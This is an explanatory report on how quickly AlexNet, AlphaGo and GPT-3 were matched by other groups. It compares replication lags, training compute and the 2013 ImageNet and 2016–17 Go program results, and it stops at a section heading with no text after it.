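# How fast AI breakthroughs were replicated: AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and after

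## The three breakthroughs and how a replication lag is measured

Sometimes one artificial intelligence (AI) group announces a system far better than anything before it, and other groups try to match it. The replication lag is the time from a stated starting event, such as the announcement of the result or the publication of the method, to another group's matching result. Three of the best-known breakthroughs are AlexNet (2012), which recognised objects in photographs, AlphaGo (2016), which played the board game Go, and GPT-3 (2020), which wrote text. Each drew on computing power and data that had been building up for years. How quickly other groups matched them is evidence about who else held those resources and how long a discoverer can expect to stay ahead.

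All three breakthroughs used neural networks. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network is given examples and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. The trained weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has them can run a copy without repeating the training. It therefore matters a good deal whether the developer publishes them. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

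Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training a language model like GPT-3 takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six run the network forwards, and four work out how each weight should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own estimate is 3.14 × 10²³.

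Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images on screens, which can carry out thousands of operations at once. Google designed its own chip for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A GPU-year is the work one GPU does in a year, and a TPU-year is the same for a TPU. These units are rough because a 2020 GPU does far more in a year than a 2012 one.

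### AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph and scored an error if none was right. In ImageNet's official scores, AlexNet's best entry had an error rate of 15.3% and the next team's best had 26.2%. According to ImageNet, the organisers gave participants preliminary results on 8 October 2012 and released the full results on 13 October. That December, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) published the method in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and made their GPU code public. They used modest resources, with 1.2 million labelled photographs from the contest and five to six days on two GPUs to train one network. One network alone had an error rate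 of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced it to 16.4%. Training those five took about 0.15 GPU-years if they all took equally long. The 15.3% entry added two networks that had trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images.

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search all the possibilities. AlphaGo narrowed the search with a policy network, which proposes promising moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. The result became public on 27 January 2016, when Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), described the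 method the same day. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players on an internet Go server. On 50 GPUs, training took about three weeks for the first policy network, a day to improve it through self-play, and a week for the value network. The total was roughly four GPU-years, not counting trial runs or the 30 million games of self-play that produced positions for the value network. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. A version on a single machine with eight GPUs still won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs of the time.

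GPT-3 is a language model, a network that learns to predict the next token of a text. OpenAI published the result and the method together in May 2020, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 tasks as written instructions, with at most a few worked examples and no further training. On some tasks it came close to the best systems trained for that task alone. With 175 billion parameters, it was ten times larger than any earlier dense model (one that uses every parameter in every calculation). It was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). OpenAI did not publish the weights, and outsiders could use the model only through a paid interface.

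GPT-3 had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text. In a discussion reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), experts found it remarkable that the new abilities came merely from making the model and its training data bigger. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. Including trial runs and preliminary experiments raises the estimate to $49 million. Cottier warns that many of the study's figures could be off by a large factor.

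### Accumulated resources and overhangs

An accumulated resource stock is computing power or data that built up before a breakthrough and was then used in it. AlexNet is the clearest example. It descended from the multilayer networks of the 1980s, which researchers already knew how to train with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Networks with many layers should have done best, but they were very hard to train, and many researchers gave up on them. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain that these networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

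The computation and the data both came from outside the neural network field. Faster GPUs provided the computation. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the data grew. The leading earlier contest had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. The first ImageNet contest, held that same year, had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. That was far too many for a small research team to label, so the organisers paid online crowd workers to do it. Any group that registered could download the training images.

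An overhang is a stock large enough that a new method can produce a sudden jump as soon as somebody finds it. The 2010 ImageNet images, for example, were available throughout the two years before AlexNet. The best entry in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2% on them. Over the next two years, work with hand-designed image features lowered the best published rate to 25.7%, and AlexNet then lowered it to 17.0%.

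The word fits the other two cases less neatly. Records of Go games had piled up on public servers, but Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo needed "a huge amount of computing power" and that DeepMind made extensive use of Google's cloud to get it. GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, where it had been accumulating for decades, but OpenAI had to pay for the computing power. So a stock can exist and still be out of reach for most people who want to use it.

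If the resources were widely held, many groups should catch up soon after learning the method, since the method was all they lacked. A long lag doesn't prove that the resources were scarce, because it can also mean that nobody was trying. It helps to look separately at well-resourced followers, groups that already had the computing power the original system needed or could readily buy it. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for their delays.

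### Where the clock starts and stops

A lag is the difference between two dates, and each date can be chosen in more than one way. For AlexNet, the lag could be measured from the results of 13 October 2012 or from the paper in December. The choice matters less because the team's public entry in the results already outlined the recipe: five convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns), 60 million parameters, two GPUs, about a week of training, and the name of the main trick against overfitting. A competent rival could therefore have begun in October, but for a group that depended on the finished code, the lag would be measured from the day the code appeared.

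DeepMind announced AlphaGo and published the paper on the same day, but it had known for 110 days, since 9 October 2015, that the program could beat a professional. Cottier estimates that the GPT-3 paper could also have come out about four months earlier if OpenAI had prepared it as fast as possible. A discoverer's real lead is therefore the replication lag plus the time the discoverer kept the result private. Sources also disagree on when GPT-3 became public. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* says OpenAI unveiled it in July 2020, two months after the paper. Starting the count two months later hardly changes a lag of two years, but it would shorten a lag of seven months considerably.

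A replication lag can end when the rival system finishes training, when its developers announce it, or when they release it for others to use. These dates can be far apart. DeepMind had trained Gopher, its rival to GPT-3, by December 2020 but announced it a year later. The training date is the right one for judging what a company could do. The release date matters to researchers who want to use the model, though some models are never released.

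A replication lag also depends on which result the rival has to match. AlexNet's 15.3% error rate required extra ImageNet images, so 16.4% is the fair target for a follower using only the contest's data. The choice between the original result and the leader's latest one matters more, because the leader usually keeps improving. DeepMind rated its Go programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated about 3,140, the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later was rated 3,739, and the May 2017 version was rated 4,858. This report uses the original result as the target, so a rival that reached the published AlphaGo's strength in May 2017 would have had a replication lag of 16 months, even though it would still have lost practically every game against DeepMind's latest version at the time.

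An annual contest gives only an upper bound on the replication lag. The ImageNet organisers compared all the programs on the same hidden test images, which makes the scores unusually trustworthy, but they did so only once a year. ImageNet (2013) dates the next set of results to 14 November 2013, about thirteen months after AlexNet's. (The date may be slightly off, since the same timetable has submissions open until 15 November.) A team that equalled AlexNet in that contest had a lag of at most about thirteen months, but it could have caught up in January and spent the rest of the year on improvements. An automated test server had been open since February 2013, so a team could learn privately that it had caught up long before the organisers published a ranking.

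### Matching, replication and the four routes of diffusion

Matching means reaching about the same measured performance, whether or not the follower used the same method or design. An explicit replication is an attempt to rebuild a particular system and reach its reported performance. The distinction matters because a strong competitor has little reason to rebuild someone else's model exactly. It will usually add its own ideas, so the result may match or beat the original without being a replication.

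Cottier sorts the ways in which a model, a dataset or an idea can reach a new group into four routes:

- Open publication: the developer makes the thing public, or lets someone else do so.
- Replication: a group trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture, and its performance on the same benchmarks differs from the original's by no more than 2%.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
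- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

Leaks and espionage are possible too, but Cottier set them aside because they did not seem to have played a part with models like GPT-3.

How much we can learn about a follower's resources from a lag depends on the route. When a developer publishes weights, thousands of people may have the model the next day, but that speed reflects the developer's decision, not what the recipients could have built. Replication and incremental research are better evidence of resources, because the follower has to find the data, the chips and the people. Multiple discovery makes the lag misleading, because a group that was already halfway there when the breakthrough was announced will seem to have caught up impossibly fast. Cottier doubts that this happened much with GPT-3, and guesses that without the published papers it would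 have taken another six months (with a 90% interval of one to 18) for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, which predict how a model improves as it grows.

Cottier calls the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because Meta had described its model OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. OPT-175B only just qualifies, since it was about 2% less accurate on average on the 14 benchmarks that both models took. It therefore counts as the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, after a lag of 23 months by Cottier's count. With a threshold of 1%, OPT-175B would have failed and the lag would have been longer, even though the model would have been just as useful. Small differences between lags that depend on such a threshold therefore mean little.

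### What a lag is made of

After hearing of a result, a team that wants to match it has to decide that it is worth pursuing, work out the method, obtain data, computing power and skilled people, train the system, and publish its own result. Some of these steps can overlap, so the total delay is not the sum of their durations, and one slow step can account for nearly all of it.

Deciding was often difficult. In the same year as AlexNet's success, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network could offer no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who tell this story, had a stake in the dispute, but they also report that the field switched to neural networks within a year or two of seeing AlexNet's result. Cottier finds something similar at DeepMind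 and Google before GPT-3. They had the engineers, data and chips, but held back because they didn't know how useful such a model would be.

The more the discoverer publishes, the less time others need to work out the method. Every developer in Cottier's case studies disclosed the design and the training settings. Cottier estimates that disclosing the settings alone cuts a follower's computing cost for a replication by only about 8%.

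Cottier estimates that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, and that the total computing cost was about 31 times that. Salaries for an average project of this kind came to about $1.7 million, a sixteenth of what it spent on computing, but that figure understates the difficulty of hiring. Cottier thinks a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, and in 2020 very few people had any. One expert quoted in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, with separate teams to build and maintain the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms and test the finished model for problems.

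Training one AlexNet network took under a week, and AlphaGo's three training stages took about a month. A lag of a year or more in replicating either system must therefore come mostly from other causes, such as failed attempts, waiting for hardware or a late start.

Outsiders are most likely to misread the publishing step. Cottier estimates that Gopher's publication was avoidably delayed by nine months, more than twice as long as GPT-3's, and thinks both developers were partly trying to keep a powerful model from spreading. A company that matches a result but never publishes leaves no date, so the first known match may not have been the first.

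## AlexNet and the 2013 ImageNet entries

The 2013 ImageNet contest used the same classification images as the 2012 contest, so its results can be compared directly with AlexNet's error rates of 16.4% when trained only on the supplied images and 15.3% when trained with extra ones. *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists 18 classification teams. Nine had error rates of 16.4% or lower, and eight of them were below 15.3%.

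| Team | Who entered | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | A company, with Matthew Zeiler as the only named member | 11.2% |
| NUS | National University of Singapore | 13.0% |
| ZF | Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, New York University | 13.5% |
| Andrew Howard | A self-employed consultant in California | 13.6% |
| OverFeat-NYU | New York University | 14.2% |
| UvA-Euvision | University of Amsterdam and the company Euvision Technologies | 14.3% |
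| Adobe | Three Adobe researchers and one from the University of Illinois | 15.2% |
| VGG | Visual Geometry Group, University of Oxford | 15.2% |
| CognitiveVision | Microsoft Research and Harbin Institute of Technology | 16.1% |

Clarifai's 11.2% entry included a network trained on extra image categories, but the company also scored 11.7% without it. The other seven teams that beat AlexNet's best score of 15.3% reported using only the contest's own images, while AlexNet had used additional data to reach that score.

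Some of these nine teams shared members. Zeiler belonged to both Clarifai and ZF, and Fergus to both ZF and OverFeat-NYU. If those three teams count as one, seven separate groups reached 16.4% and six reached 15.3%. The New York group also had a long head start, because its member Yann LeCun had worked since the late 1980s on convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Computer History Museum). Hsu also describes a Swiss laboratory that trained a convolutional network on GPUs in 2011 and won four image-recognition contests with it, though on smaller datasets. Some followers thus knew much of the method before October 2012, and a lag counted from AlexNet's results leaves out the years they had already spent on it.

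Switching to convolutional networks made a large difference. In ImageNet's 2012 results, AlexNet's team was the only one of six to use one, and in 2013 sixteen of the 18 teams did. Three of the groups that AlexNet had beaten entered again. Amsterdam cut its error rate from 29.6% to 14.3% with convolutional networks. Oxford had scored 27.0% with hand-designed features, and got 15.2% by combining a newer version of that approach with a convolutional network, which scored 17.7% alone. University of Tokyo researchers had come second in 2012 with 26.2%, and a 2013 team with several of the same members kept to hand-designed features and improved only to 24.4%. This is hardly a controlled experiment, but all three groups had the same images and the same year to work in.

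### Training on a single GPU

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a home computer with two Nvidia GPUs. According to Hsu, the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Training one network took five to six days, or 10 to 12 GPU-days.

The teams that followed AlexNet used about as much GPU time per network as it had. Every classification team that gave a training time used a single GPU. Clarifai trained its 65-million-parameter network for 10 days, and a single network of this kind scored 12.5%. ZF trained each of its models for more than a week, IBM finished its training in 10 days, and BUPT-Orange, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company Orange, took a week. Amsterdam also used one GPU, for networks with 76 million parameters.

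Most of the leading teams averaged the predictions of several networks, which multiplied the training time. Training five networks like AlexNet would take 50 to 60 GPU-days, or about two months on one card. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) describes an entry that reduced the training needed. It combined ten networks, five of which took enlarged images as input. Howard started those five from networks he had already trained, so each needed 30 passes through the training images instead of 90. All ten together took fewer passes than seven networks trained from scratch.

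Hardware like that used for AlexNet was therefore very widely available. A university laboratory with a few graphics cards had enough to replicate the work, and so did a consultant working alone. Spending more seems to have helped little. Howard's error rate of 13.6% beat those of the teams from Adobe, Microsoft and IBM. Running a trained network took even less hardware. Amsterdam's team processed all the test images for one of its entries on an iPhone 5s, at two images a second, with an error rate of 16.6%.

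### Two attempts to rebuild AlexNet

Most of the 2013 teams altered AlexNet's design in the hope of beating it. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, instead wanted to reproduce it and give other researchers a copy. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, posted on 6 October 2013) describes how the team followed AlexNet's architecture and training procedure with two small differences. They squashed each photograph into a square, whereas Krizhevsky had cropped it. They also skipped a step that randomly shifts the colours of the training images so that a network learns to cope with changes in lighting.

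Berkeley's contest entry used one network and had an error rate of 19.2%, while AlexNet reached 16.4% with five. A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images, a separate labelled set that teams use to check their progress. The validation and test images seem to have been about equally hard, since the five-network AlexNet scored 16.4% on both. The gap between single networks was therefore about one percentage point, which the Berkeley team attributed to the missing colour step.

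Whether this counts as a successful replication depends on the measure. When only the first guess counts, Berkeley's network had an error rate of 42.9% on the validation images and AlexNet had 40.7%. This 2.2-point gap slightly exceeds the 2% threshold that Cottier used for GPT-3, but the one-point gap with five guesses is within it. By the five-guess measure, the explicit replication came just under 12 months after AlexNet's results, or about ten months after the paper.

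The New York copy was closer to the original. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to understand why AlexNet worked, and began by rebuilding it. Their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, was first posted on 12 November 2013. The revised version of 28 November reports that a single network with exactly AlexNet's architecture had an error rate of 18.1% on the validation images, compared with 18.2% for the original. Zeiler and Fergus then made pictures of what each layer responded to, to find faults in the design. After they changed the first layers to examine the image in smaller patches and finer steps, the error rate of a single network fell to 16.5%. An ensemble of six networks reached 14.8% on the test images.

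Once a group had a working copy, it could improve on the original with fairly little effort. Howard kept AlexNet's architecture but trained it on more varied crops and colours. He also averaged the network's predictions over 90 versions of each test photograph, where AlexNet had used ten. One such network had an error rate of 15.9% on the validation images, lower than that of five AlexNet networks combined. Doubling the size of the last layers made almost no difference.

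### Code, weights and people

Other groups could start before the December paper came out. Krizhevsky presented the architecture and technical details at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. His slides had the same title as the paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and ImageNet began posting the workshop's slides on 21 October. The training images were already public.

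The code that spread most widely was *cuda-convnet*, Krizhevsky's public library for training convolutional networks on Nvidia cards, including the gaming cards of the time. Howard started from it, the Berkeley team extended it to train their network, and the Chinese team Trimps-Soushen based its entry on it. The Singapore team thanked "Alex" for sharing the core code, which could mean the public library or something he sent them directly.

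The library was only part of what Krizhevsky had used. According to Hsu, he first wrote it for a much smaller set of images, then extended it for AlexNet with support for several GPUs and other features. The public version did not gain multi-GPU training until July 2014, and the museum released the original AlexNet code only in March 2025. Another important part was dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step to keep the network from memorising its examples. ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a 2013 copy of cuda-convnet whose owner had added dropout. Someone who downloaded the library in early 2013 therefore had fast code, but still had to reconstruct the rest of the method from the paper.

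Berkeley made its network much easier for others to use by releasing the trained weights along with its code, called decaf. People without a GPU could use it too, since an ordinary eight-core computer processed about 40 images a second. Trained weights were especially valuable to researchers with few labelled photographs of their own. Zeiler and Fergus tested this kind of reuse on Caltech-101, an older collection of object photographs, with 30 training images per category. A convolutional network trained from scratch on those images was right 46.5% of the time. When they reused the layers of a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only the final step, accuracy rose to 86.5%. By November 2013, some teams were already reusing published networks rather than replicating them. In that year's separate contest for locating objects in photographs, a team from NEC Labs and the University of Missouri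 used a publicly available classification model.

Yangqing Jia of the Berkeley team wrote Caffe as a successor to decaf in the second year after AlexNet. No 2013 ImageNet team mentions it. By April 2014, the blog post *3x faster convolutions in Theano* (2014) listed it with cuda-convnet and Torch7 among several libraries for training convolutional networks on GPUs. One of the object-detection teams in the 2014 ImageNet results used pretrained Caffe models.

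Know-how also moved when people changed jobs. Google bought the company that AlexNet's three inventors had founded. Google's entry in the 2014 contest, GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%, the lowest of any team. Its designers included Jia and a former member of the OverFeat-NYU team, Pierre Sermanet, both of whom were at Google by then (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going deeper with convolutions*).

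### Convolutional networks that fell short

Seven of the 16 teams with convolutional networks failed to match AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. Berkeley fell short with a single network, for the reasons already given. The other six had the same paper, images and type of hardware as the successful teams, but some were still well behind.

The most surprising entry is Minerva-MSRA, whose team came from Microsoft Research and four Chinese universities. The team had built its own training software, which ran 30% to 40% faster than cuda-convnet on one GPU and could also run on a cluster of servers. It used AlexNet as its baseline and tried networks with up to about 120 million parameters, twice as many as AlexNet. Its best error rate was 21.7%. CognitiveVision, which shared two researchers with Minerva-MSRA, reached 16.1%, so a shortage of chips or talent at Microsoft can hardly explain the gap. Minerva-MSRA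 made many changes at once, replacing AlexNet's units with newer kinds, adding connections that skipped layers, and adjusting the learning rate and the dropout rate during training. It didn't enter an unmodified copy of AlexNet, so we can't tell whether these changes raised the error rate or the baseline was already weak.

Orange and BUPT-Orange, which shared two members, both had error rates of about 25.2%. BUPT-Orange used five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, as AlexNet did, and trained for a week. When Zeiler and Fergus retrained their copy of AlexNet without two of its five convolutional layers, its error rate rose from 18.1% to 22.1%, which was still lower than BUPT-Orange's. The fault probably lay in how BUPT-Orange trained its network. Training involves many settings that a paper can describe only briefly. Howard, for instance, trained until the error rate stopped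 improving, cut the size of the weight adjustments tenfold, and repeated the process.

Trimps-Soushen cut training to two days and used 35 million parameters. Its error rate of 26.2% was no better than that of the 2012 runner-up, which had used hand-designed features. Deep Punx, a team from Saint Petersburg State University, got 20.9% by averaging several networks, but one of its variants had an error rate of 99.5%, the same as making five random guesses among the 1,000 categories. Presumably that network had learned nothing, or a bug had scrambled its answers.

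Most of these problems were temporary. In the 2014 contest, the ORANGE-BUPT team reached an error rate of 15.2% with seven networks. In the part of that contest limited to the supplied images, 15 of 22 teams had error rates of 16.4% or less. A group that started with the right hardware but little experience could take nearly two years to match AlexNet.

### Matches before November 2013

The 13 months between the two sets of results are only an upper bound, as with any annual contest. (Teams could update their entries until 22 November 2013, so some of the listed scores may be a week newer than the first results.)

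Several teams had clearly matched AlexNet some time before the deadline. Howard sent a description with an early version of his entry, in which he reported an error rate of 14.2% on the validation images and planned to add more networks. Zeiler and Fergus list 12 variants of AlexNet and of their own design, each trained from scratch. One network took them about 12 days to train on a single gaming card. If every variant took that long, all 12 would have taken 144 GPU-days, which is nearly five months on one card or five weeks on four. They must have had a basic copy of AlexNet before most of that work, but how long before the deadline depends on how many cards they had.

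The classification list also leaves out groups that entered only other parts of the contest. A University of Illinois team in the object-detection task began by training a network like AlexNet on the 2012 classification images, and reported an error rate of 41%. This figure probably counts only the network's first guess, in which case it is practically the same as AlexNet's 40.7%.

The earliest dated evidence is Rosenberg (2013), *Improving Photo Search*, a June 2013 post from Google's image search team. The post describes how Google built and trained models similar to AlexNet with its own software for large neural networks. On Google's test set, these models had twice the average precision of the other approaches the team had tried. Average precision measures how well a search ranks the right results. Google then acquired the rights to the technology and launched a new photo search in May.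 By Rosenberg's account, going from academic laboratory to product took "just a little over six months".

Google had its own copies before the purchase, so within about seven months of AlexNet's results and perhaps much sooner. This is weaker evidence than an ImageNet score, because Google used a different measure and different photographs. The launch can't count as an independent match either, because Google had bought the rights to the original by then. Even so, a company with plenty of computing power and its own neural-network software seems to have needed much less than 13 months. Google had no team on the 2013 classification list, so anyone relying on the contest alone would have dated its first match to 2014.

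## AlphaGo and the rival Go programs of 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo was harder to copy than AlexNet because it had more parts. The method that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published on 27 January 2016 combined neural networks, trained on human games and on self-play, with Monte Carlo tree search. In this kind of search, the program builds a tree of possible sequences of moves from the current position. Each time it adds a move, it plays a fast simulated game from there to the end (a rollout) and records who won. It then spends more time on the moves with better records. AlphaGo's policy and value networks guided this search, and the program combined the value network's estimates with the rollout results.

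### What rivals already had

Tree search and policy networks were both publicly known before AlphaGo. All the leading Go programs had used Monte Carlo techniques since 2008, according to computer-go.info, a site that lists matches between people and programs. In December 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described a network built at the University of Edinburgh that predicted up to 44.4% of expert players' moves. The same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% for a network that, without any search, played as well as a program that simulated two million positions per move. All four of that network's creators later worked on AlphaGo, so DeepMind had disclosed one of AlphaGo's main components to rivals 13 months before it announced the result.

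Facebook was the large company best placed to use it. Its researchers began work on Darkforest, a Go program, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), and a first version was playing on KGS, an online Go server, by the end of August. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a network that predicted the next three moves instead of one. The change hardly improved the network's accuracy but made the program much stronger. Without search, their best network won 72.6% of games against Pachi, an open-source program making 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11.0% for the network from DeepMind and its partners.

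Darkforest's training data came from public KGS games and a collection that anyone could buy. Training a network took about two weeks on four GPUs, or 0.15 GPU-years, compared with roughly four GPU-years for AlphaGo. Using tree search and 44 GPUs, Darkforest held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. (Amateurs rise through the kyu grades to 1 dan and then to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.)

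AlphaGo, running on a single machine with eight GPUs, had beaten programs of that class almost every time, so the number of chips can't explain the gap. Darkforest had no value network and learned only from human games. Tian and Zhu listed joint training of the network and the search as future work.

Facebook's program, Darkforest, never caught up. In March 2016 it lost to the professional Kobayashi Koichi despite a handicap of three extra stones, and in August it lost to a 1-dan professional with the same handicap. Facebook released the program to the public that year and was no longer actively working on it by September 2017 (Okun 2017, *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition*). Facebook could have afforded more hardware, so the more likely explanation is that Go was not a priority.

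### Tencent's Fine Art

Tencent, a Chinese internet company, started much later. Team leader Liu Yongsheng told the technology outlet Synced that Tencent vice-president Yao Xing messaged him on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's announcement, to ask whether he was confident about building a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about it. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu promised a demo within a month.

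The demo was ready on 4 March and played at about 5 kyu, the level of an intermediate amateur. Tencent made the project official at the end of March, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. By the end of June the program, later named Fine Art, had passed amateur 6 dan. Tencent had taken two months to commit fully and another three to reach the level of a very strong amateur.

From August, Fine Art played under pseudonyms on Fox, Tencent's own Go server. It beat a professional for the first time on 23 August, and on 4 September it won eight games in a row against another. It began playing under its own name on 1 November and beat Jiang Weijie, a world champion, the next day. Later that month it won one of two games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and five of six against Park Junghwan, Korea's top player. After 14 February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against national and world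 champions.

Once ordinary players could no longer beat Fine Art, Tencent's team found it hard to measure the program's progress or spot its weaknesses. Professionals on the Fox server, whose help would have been hard to get elsewhere, exposed those weaknesses and helped analyse the lost games. Tencent also brought in a 9-dan professional as a training partner.

China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) reports that Fine Art had won 388 of 509 games against more than 100 well-known players by 9 March 2017. It won 16 of its 21 games against Ke Jie. Synced reports 406 wins in 534 games by the same date and says that the opponents included amateurs. Both counts give a win rate of 76%, which understates how strong Fine Art was by March because they include games played by weaker versions. Quartz's *Google's Alpha Go now has a serious game-playing rival* reports that Fine Art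 won ten games in a row against Ke Jie after an update in February.

Those were all online games on Tencent's own server. Fine Art's first big test elsewhere was the UEC Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs in Tokyo, where it won all 11 of its games on 18 and 19 March 2017. The organisers had invited AlphaGo, but Yu (2017) reports that its team declined.

The exhibition matches after each year's cup show how much the best programs had improved. In March 2016 the top two, Zen and Darkforest, each received a three-stone handicap against Kobayashi, and only Zen won. A year later, according to CWI's record of the series, that year's top two played Ichiriki Ryo, a 7-dan professional, without a handicap, and both won.

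A team of 13 had built Fine Art in about a year. Liu said its overall design more or less followed the AlphaGo paper, with new methods for generating self-play games and a more accurate value network. In Cottier's terms this was incremental research, since the team did not try to rebuild AlphaGo exactly.

It is much less clear how much computing power Fine Art used. Liu said that the version running across several machines needed fewer resources than DeepMind had published for AlphaGo, and that a "centralized" version, presumably on a single machine, was nearly as strong. If Liu meant the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, which used 176 GPUs, Fine Art played on fewer than that. Liu did not say how many chips Fine Art used. On training, Liu said only that Tencent's cloud platform had generated high-quality data for it, so Tencent could have used far more computing power than DeepMind on self-play.

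### DeepZenGo

A much smaller group was not far behind. The Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima had spent years developing Zen, a commercial Go program, and began rebuilding it with deep learning after AlphaGo's victories. The new version, DeepZenGo, had support from the video-sharing company Dwango and the University of Tokyo, according to CDRinfo's *Go Master Cho Wins Final Game Against DeepZenGo AI Platform* (2016).

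In November 2016 DeepZenGo played three even games (games without a handicap) against Cho Chikun, with two hours of thinking time each. Lisy (2016), in *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1*, notes that many people considered Cho the best player in the world in the 1980s, and judges that he was still playing at a top professional level. DeepZenGo led for most of the first game but lost after a mistake near the end. It won the second on 20 November by killing a large group of Cho's stones, and lost the third.

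DeepZenGo played this match on one computer with four Nvidia Titan X graphics cards. In another even game in 2016, Zen used a single graphics card and 30 seconds a move to beat the 6-dan professional Yongil Ha. Playing at professional level therefore needed only a well-equipped workstation. Training may have needed much more, and Dwango's support could have included hardware for it.

The following March, DeepZenGo, again running on four Titan X cards, came second to Fine Art in the UEC Cup. Its co-developer Hideki Kato wrote in a message that Fine Art had beaten it easily (quoted in Uberdude, 2017, *Games from 10th UEC Cup*). Two days after the cup, DeepZenGo entered the World Go Championship against three leading professionals. It lost to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan and beat Iyama Yuta (CWI, *World Go Championship 2017*).

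In August, however, DeepZenGo won a 12-program contest in China that Fine Art had entered as a favourite. Brian Lee, who had been working alone for four months on a program called MuGo, finished far behind in eleventh place. Andrew Howard, also working alone, had beaten AlexNet's score within 13 months of its results. The comparison is not quite fair because MuGo was only about six months old, but a Go program also had more parts to get right.

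### Three standards, three lags

All these lags start from DeepMind's announcement on 27 January 2016.

| Standard | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a top professional in one even game | 9 months (Jiang Weijie, 2 November 2016) | Just under 10 months (Cho Chikun, 20 November 2016) |
| Beating top professionals consistently | About 12½ months (from 14 February 2017) | Not by March 2017 |
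| Equalling AlphaGo's current version | No sign of it before AlphaGo retired in May 2017 | No sign of it before AlphaGo retired in May 2017 |

Of these results, the closest to DeepMind's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, is Fine Art's run of eight wins against one professional on 4 September 2016, just over seven months after DeepMind's announcement. Fine Art's games were played online, though, while Fan Hui had played a formal match.

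A single win in an even game is the weakest standard, because a player can have a bad day. DeepZenGo met it, then lost two of its three games against top players four months later. Consistent wins are closer to what AlphaGo achieved against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Fine Art reached that standard 11 months after the match.

### Catching a leader that keeps improving

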